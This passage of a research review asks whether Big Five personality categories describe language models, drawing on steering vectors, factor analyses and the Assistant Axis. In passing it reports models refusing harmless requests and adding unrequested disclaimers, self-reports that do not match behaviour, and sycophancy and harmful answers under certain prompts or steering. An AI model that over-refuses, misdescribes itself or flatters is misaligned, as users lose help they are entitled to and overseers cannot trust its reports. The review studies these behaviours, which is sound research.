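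Part of the loss may come from how it was measured. The layer and coefficient were chosen because they worked best on the original kind of question, so some decline was likely on any new test. The judge model and the scoring scale also changed between the two stages. Neither problem easily explains why the loss was larger for summaries than for emails.

None of the 36 styles is a Big Five trait, and personality might transfer better or worse than these styles do. An extraversion vector may have little effect on a summary of a news article, which offers few opportunities to be sociable. A conscientiousness vector could still affect how carefully the model checks the facts and how much it leaves out, but a judge that scores only the tone of the summary would not detect this.

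## Whether human personality categories fit the insides of models

Successful steering towards extraversion shows that some direction in the model makes its text more extraverted. It doesn't show that the model organises personality around the Big Five, because contrastive extraction returns a direction for any contrast that someone can describe. If the Big Five are only labels that researchers apply to the model, there is no particular reason to expect five dimensions rather than two or twelve, or to expect findings about extraverted people to hold for an extraverted chatbot.

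### A direction for Coke and Pepsi

The mean difference is just as easy to calculate for a meaningless contrast as for a meaningful one. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) uses contrasts from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales between two words or phrases. It computes directions in Qwen2.5-7B for 385 of these scales. Most are ordinary, such as warm–cold, but they also include Coke–Pepsi, Greek–Roman and plastic–wooden.

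The Coke–Pepsi direction even passed a quality check, which required a judge model to score at least ten replies per pole as clearly expressing that pole. Qwen could evidently play a Coke person and a Pepsi person well enough for the judge to tell them apart, but this doesn't show that Qwen sorts people by soft drink.

Geng and colleagues didn't steer, so their Coke–Pepsi direction might have no effect on the text. But even successful steering is no more evidence for the Big Five than for other personality categories. The 20 patterns that Liu and colleagues steered come from five inventories that divide personality in different ways. One of them, the UPPS, divides impulsiveness into five kinds, whereas the NEO-PI-R, a Big Five inventory, treats it as a single facet of neuroticism.

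Even perfect steering wouldn't show which trait axes are the right ones. Suppose the vector e makes text more extraverted, the vector o makes it more open, and the effects of vectors add up. Then e + o makes text more outgoing and imaginative, and e − o makes it more outgoing and conventional. Half the sum of these new vectors is e, and half their difference is o, so the new pair can produce every personality that the old pair can. A researcher who started with "outgoing visionary" and "outgoing traditionalist" as the basic traits would find two vectors that steer equally well.

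Zhang and colleagues adopt the Big Five as an established framework and search for features that match its labels. They conclude that models contain "controllable trait-like representations", which fairly describes what they found. But their search could not have found a different set of traits, because they only looked for these five.

Better evidence would come from a test that the Big Five could fail. Tang and colleagues have written contrasting sentences for all 30 facets, so a researcher could steer each facet in turn and score the text on all 30. If the Big Five describes the model's internals, steering with the anxiety vector should change the scores for depression and self-consciousness, which also belong to neuroticism, more than the scores for trust or order. Regrouping the facets at random many times would show how large a difference to expect by chance. A researcher could also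 start from a wide range of behaviour, chosen without the Big Five in mind, and look for the dimensions that best explain it, which is roughly how psychologists found the Big Five in people.

### What the Big Five summarises

The Big Five describes differences between people. Talkativeness, assertiveness and energy count as one trait because they tend to go together across a population. We could not discover that pattern by studying one person, however closely.

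Factor analysis works out the underlying traits from such correlations. In the simplest version, which Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, use to explain the method, each answer has two parts:

x = λw + ε

Here x is the answer to a question, w is the respondent's level of the trait, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. The loading, λ, measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. When scores are standardised, λ is the correlation between the answer and the trait. If "I talk a lot" has a loading of 0.8 on extraversion and "I make friends easily" has a loading of 0.7, the answers should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, as long as they have nothing in common besides extraversion. Researchers estimate the loadings from the observed correlations.

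Exploratory factor analysis looks for the factors that best explain the correlations. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which questions belong to which factor, then measures how well the data fit. The correlations alone don't determine the axes, because "outgoing visionary" and "outgoing traditionalist" would explain the answers as well as extraversion and openness do. Steering doesn't determine the axes either, for the same reason. Psychologists usually choose axes that give a simple structure, in which each question has a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the rest. Human answers to Big Five questionnaires come fairly close to this.

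The method needs respondents who differ, because a question that everyone answers the same way doesn't correlate with anything. With language models, it isn't obvious what counts as a respondent. A researcher can sample one model's answers many times, give one model many personas, or compare many models. The answers then vary because of random sampling, the descriptions in the prompts, or differences in training, respectively. None of these is much like the causes of personality differences in people, so there is little reason to assume the same factors will appear in models.

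A questionnaire also has to work the same way for both groups, a requirement called measurement invariance. Respondents with the same level of a trait should be equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. "I am the life of the party" would fail this requirement in a country without parties, because even the most extraverted people there would have to disagree. A chatbot has never been to a party, so its answer must depend on something other than experience.

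### Personas and repeated samples

Sühr and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. They first gave the models the 50-item IPIP questionnaire without personas and measured what they call agree bias, the average score on ordinary statements minus the average on reverse-scored ones, after reversing those scores. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 5 − 1 = 4. Just over a million people averaged close to 0. GPT-4 got 0.6, higher than 89% of people but still within the human range. The other two models got 1.5, which is very rare in people.

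They then gave each model 100 personas, such as a vegan who does yoga every day and works in marketing, and had it answer the 60 questions of the BFI-2. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the five-factor structure explains the answers than the assumption that no two questions are related. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and researchers usually require at least 0.95. Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when answers to questions on the same scale are correlated. The ranges cover asking all the questions in one conversation and asking each in a new one.

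| Respondents | Reliability | Fit of the five factors (CFI) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.53–0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.24–0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.85–0.94 | 0.29–0.32 |

The CFI for human answers is also well below 0.95, and it comes from the IPIP questionnaire rather than the BFI-2, so a poor CFI alone doesn't show that models differ from people. Better evidence comes from a more detailed analysis that allowed for three sub-factors per trait and a general tendency to agree. Human answers then reached an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit, but the analysis never reached a solution with the models' answers.

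Reliability can be misleading. Llama 2 has the highest reliability in the table and one of the worst fits. If a model answered all 60 questions according to how nice the persona seemed, each of the five scales would be highly reliable, but they would all measure niceness. When the analysis covered one trait at a time, GPT-4's answers fit almost as well as people's, with a CFI of 0.74 to 0.78 against 0.79 for people. Most of the misfit therefore appears when the analysis has to separate all five traits.

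Two features of the design put the models at a disadvantage. A sample of 100 respondents is small for 60 questions, and small samples tend to make the fit look worse than it is. The personas also consist mostly of hobbies and jobs. A human marketing manager who does yoga has a definite level of neuroticism, but the persona doesn't specify one, so the model's answers may reflect different levels from one question to the next.

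In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) sampled about 400 sets of answers to two questionnaires from each of three GPT models, without using personas, and compared them with the answers of 365 people in the UK. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures six traits, roughly the Big Five plus honesty-humility. The other covers dark traits such as psychopathy.

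GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some questions every time, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark traits, the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the standard check for whether there are any common factors. On the HEXACO-60, the expected structure fitted the human answers only moderately, with a CFI of 0.75. For GPT-3.5, the same analysis produced impossible correlations of more than 1 between factors, and for GPT-4 it did not converge. An exploratory analysis gave mostly arbitrary groups of questions. In both models the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored questions, so it probably reflects how the questions are worded rather than a trait.

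GPT-3.5's average score for sadistic cruelty was higher than people's, but average scores don't show how traits relate to each other. Its honesty-humility scores rose with its scores on all four dark traits, with correlations of 0.40 or 0.41, whereas in people these correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57. GPT-3.5 therefore probably doesn't have honesty-humility or psychopathy in the usual sense.

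However, the answers varied only because of random sampling, which is a bit like giving one person the same test 400 times. We wouldn't expect the six human factors to appear in the variation between that person's answers either. The results are a good reason to distrust personality scores from repeated sampling, but they provide little evidence about how a model represents different characters.

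### Many models as a population

Comparing many models is closer to human research, since each model is a separate case with its own history. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first checked whether questions written for people suit models. The original questions did not adequately represent the traits as they would apply to a model (they lacked sufficient content validity), but adapted versions could. The researchers then gave the best of five Big Five inventories to 244 models from 49 families.

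Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits effectively formed a single trait, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning suggested that alignment training moves scores towards socially desirable traits.

Most of these models were presumably trained in similar ways to be pleasant and helpful, so the study is like a personality survey of people at job interviews. Four traits could appear as one because the models learned to give the same flattering answers to different degrees. The study also includes about five models per family, and related models probably answer alike, so it has fewer than 244 independent cases.

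Still, this is the best evidence against using the Big Five to compare models, because the sample is large and varied and the researchers checked the questions first. It has less bearing on steering, which usually changes the character that one model portrays. Models could be very similar to one another even if each can portray both a recluse and a show-off.

### What models learn from human text

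*Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, the study that used prompts to set each trait to one of nine levels, provides the main evidence that human questionnaires can work on models. It tested 18 models and found that some gave reliable and valid scores under particular prompts, with better results for larger and instruction-tuned models. Sühr and colleagues used its personas with other models and found lower reliability. They suggest that the earlier questionnaire may have done better because it had 300 questions, or that the earlier study's PaLM models may have been better at simulating people. The three models they tested are now several generations old, so the persona test would be worth repeating on current ones.

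The poor fit may also come from the way of measuring rather than from the human categories. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of how psychologists use language models, reports that human factor structures fit models' questionnaire answers poorly. But it describes another method, which infers a model's values from free text instead of ratings. The resulting profiles largely reproduced the structure in Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which places compatible values next to each other in a circle. Personality might likewise show a more human structure when it is measured from free text.

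A more basic reason to expect some human structure is that models learn from text in which people constantly describe each other, and predicting such text well requires learning which traits go together. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used language models to analyse three sets of trait words from classic studies. It found a general factor that ran from undesirable to desirable traits and correlated at 0.86 with the one from the original research. Part of the good–bad dimension that appears when researchers steer one trait and measure the others may therefore come from ordinary language, not only from chat training or carelessly prepared data.

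Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that models have the Big Five themselves built in. They showed language models 208 personal stories, asked for an adjective that described the author, and recorded the probability of each of 100 trait adjectives. They then used singular value decomposition to reduce these probabilities to a few dimensions. The first five accounted for 74.3% of the variance, with a clear drop after the fifth, and Suh and colleagues matched each of the five to a Big Five trait.

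The Big Five were already in the data, although later papers tend to cite this result as a discovery of them in a model's probabilities. GPT-4 wrote the stories under instructions to be, for example, extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and closed to experience. The original set contained ten stories for each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low, so the personas were designed to differ on exactly five traits. The 100 adjectives were also standard markers of those traits. Finding five dimensions shows, impressively, that the models can recover personality from a story that doesn't name it, but the experiment had little chance of finding any other number.

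The match to the five traits is also looser than the summary suggests. On the first dimension, which Suh and colleagues call extraversion, the adjective with the highest loading is "careless". On the second, which they call openness, the ten highest and ten lowest adjectives include nine extraversion adjectives and only four openness adjectives. The openness label isn't arbitrary, though, because a story's position on the second dimension predicted whether its author was meant to be open in 80% of cases, compared with 66% for extraversion.

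Geng and colleagues used a much broader set of traits and looked at activations instead of probabilities. They took 77 million human ratings of about 2,000 fictional characters and calculated how strongly each pair of rating scales correlated across characters. To get correlations from the model, they had Qwen2.5-7B act out each end of each scale in ten situations while playing characters who scored high or low on that scale. They computed the mean difference in activations for each scale, then correlated the resulting vectors with each other.

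Across 73,920 pairs of scales, the relationships between human ratings correlated at 0.77 with the similarities between the model's vectors. So if people tend to see brave characters as loyal, for example, the model's vectors for bravery and loyalty are likely to point in similar directions. Synonyms explain little of this, because the correlation was still 0.71 after excluding pairs of scales that people treat as nearly interchangeable. The character names in the prompts explain more, since on the same 220 scales the correlation was 0.78 with names and 0.64 with prompts that gave only the trait. This may be partly because the names came from the human ratings, and so passed some of the human structure to the model.

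The directions also carried over to a different kind of text. Geng and colleagues ran the model on lines spoken by 256 characters who had not been used as examples, and compared the activations with each direction. The profiles agreed moderately with the human ratings (median correlation 0.33). Agreement was weakest for characters whose way of speaking hides their nature. Aladdin's clever talk, for instance, gave him a studious and disciplined profile.

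This is good evidence that a model's trait directions reflect how people think traits go together. But the directions vary along two main dimensions, not five. The first explains 37% of the variance among the directions and is roughly intellectual competence, running from knowledgeable and precise to ignorant and vague. The second is warmth, which explains 22%. Every other dimension explains less than 10%. The same two dimensions appeared in a 1968 study in which people judged how similar trait words were.

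Finding two main dimensions doesn't rule out a finer structure with five. The result also depends on which scales are included, since adding more scales about intelligence would give competence a larger share of the variance. We would need to apply the same analysis to the human ratings and compare the number of dimensions to tell whether the model's structure is coarser than the human one. Geng and colleagues also point out that even if the two structures match, the model may not use that structure when it writes.

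A model can also represent how traits go together in people without having those traits, just as a novelist can write convincing misers without being stingy. So Geng and colleagues can find human structure in how one model represents characters, while Zierahn and colleagues find hardly any in how models describe themselves, without contradiction. Steering mostly draws on the representation of characters, so human categories are better justified for steering than for comparing one company's model with another's, although the evidence so far supports warmth and competence more than the Big Five.

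### Whether the label only has to be useful

Someone who wants a livelier chatbot may not care how the model organises personality. They only need an extraversion vector that makes the text livelier without lowering its quality. The Big Five are also convenient for this purpose because most users understand the trait names.

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this view in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, although they used prompts rather than steering. They set each trait to low, medium or high in five models and ran standard benchmarks. Low conscientiousness considerably worsened results on tests of truthfulness, ethics and sycophancy, and lowered general knowledge scores. This probably matters to anyone deploying a model with a relaxed, disorganised persona. In some models, the safety results changed while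 general knowledge scores hardly did.

But the low-conscientiousness prompt described the model as "extremely irresponsible", "extremely lazy" and "extremely careless", among other things. A model that follows this prompt will get more answers wrong whether or not conscientiousness is a natural category for it. A prompt that used only "careless" might have had the same effect. To show that the broader label is useful, researchers would have to test whether it predicts the changes better than narrower labels and labels from other schemes.

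The label can also lead readers to assume too much. Agreeable people tend to cooperate, forgive and keep their temper, so readers may expect the same of a model labelled "agreeable". Each of these behaviours needs its own test in the model, and the results for social skills under steering were mixed.

### Dimensions drawn from model behaviour

Several researchers have repeated the psychologists' original procedure on models instead of using the categories it produced for humans. *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* describes 400 interview-like interactions with various models. Raters scored the models' behaviour on adjectives that people commonly use to describe personality, and exploratory factor analysis produced five stable factors: antagonism, spirit, conscientiousness, negative introversion and simple-mindedness.

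The paper concludes that models and humans have different traits, but judging by their names, the factors look similar to human traits. Antagonism is close to low agreeableness, simple-mindedness is close to low openness, and conscientiousness has the same name. This similarity partly results from the method, because ratings on human adjectives can only reveal dimensions that those adjectives describe.

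Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this by writing 300 questionnaire items about things models in particular do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered them all 30 times. The answers again gave five factors, but these were responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The factors were very stable, with similarities of at least 0.957 between the loadings in repeated analyses (1 means identical). The answers are still self-descriptions, and as the title indicates, they don't match behaviour well.

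In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 records of models at work on tasks such as programming, research and customer dialogue, and analysed a balanced sample of 27,803 from 80 models. For each record, they calculated 211 measures of the model's actions, such as how often one kind of step follows another, and 107 measures of its language, such as the share of emotional words. They then used a statistical model to remove the effects of the task and of the software through which the language model acted.

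They kept only the measures that behaved like traits. A measure had to be stable within a task and rank the models similarly across tasks, and at least 10% of its variation had to come from differences between models. Of the 318 measures, 79 met these criteria. Factor analysis reduced these to six dimensions, two for actions (planful and deliberate) and four for language (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist). GPT-5.1 was the least planful model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most responsible.

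These dimensions were almost uncorrelated with the models' own Big Five scores. The average absolute correlation was 0.11, and unrelated scores would give about 0.1 by chance with this many models. Even the energetic dimension correlated at only 0.07 with self-reported extraversion. Models' questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what they do, so this is stronger evidence against the questionnaires than against extraversion as a description of behaviour.

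The number of factors, six, also depends partly on the procedure. Zhao and colleagues analysed actions and language separately, so no factor could include both. A human-like conscientiousness, which would show in both careful planning and responsible language, would have been split in two. Planful models also succeeded at more tasks, and newer models were more planful, so the planfulness dimension may partly measure ability.

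The Assistant Axis comes from activations instead of behaviour. Anthropic reports that researchers prompted three open models to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each one. In all three models, the direction along which the characters' activations differed most ran from roles such as consultant, analyst and evaluator to roles such as ghost, hermit and leviathan. The mean difference between the ordinary Assistant's activations and those of the other characters pointed in nearly the same direction.

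The mean difference would have existed anyway, as it does for Coke and Pepsi. This axis is more convincing because the analysis of the 275 characters found it without using the Assistant as a label. It also appeared in models before chat training, where it was associated with therapists, consultants and coaches.

Steering along the axis also changes behaviour. Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to take on other identities, sometimes with invented names and careers. Steering towards it made them more resistant to 1,100 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Limiting activations to their normal range along the axis roughly halved the rate of harmful answers without reducing scores on capability tests. No Big Five direction has comparable evidence, though the axis also depends on the choice of characters, and a list without ghosts and leviathans might have a different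 main dimension.

| Source | What varied | Dimensions | Closest Big Five traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Identifying Personality Factors* | interviews with various models, rated on human adjectives | antagonism, spirit, conscientiousness, negative introversion, simple-mindedness | agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness, openness |
| Contreras | self-descriptions of 25 models | responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness, verbosity | extraversion and agreeableness, in part |
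| Zhao and colleagues | actions and language of 80 models | planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic, absolutist | conscientiousness, extraversion |
| Geng and colleagues | directions for 385 scales in one model | competence, warmth | openness and conscientiousness, agreeableness |
| Anthropic | activations for 275 characters in three models | similarity to the Assistant | none |

The last column is a judgement based mostly on the names of the dimensions, and nobody seems to have measured the overlap inside a single model. It suggests that the dimensions are most like the Big Five when they are derived from human trait words, and least like them when they are derived from things that only models do. Guardedness and similarity to the Assistant matter a great deal to anyone who uses a chatbot, but human personality inventories have no questions about them.

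Competence and similarity to the Assistant may be related, since one would expect the characters at the Assistant end to be precise and well informed. An easy check would be to compute both directions in the same model and measure the angle between them.

Neuroticism is almost absent from the table, except perhaps as part of negative introversion. Yet several models have a direction along which steering makes their text much more anxious. Factor analysis across models can only find dimensions on which the models differ, and nearly all chat models are calm by default. Steering can produce behaviour that no model shows without it, so the factors found by comparing models don't cover every way in which steering can change them.
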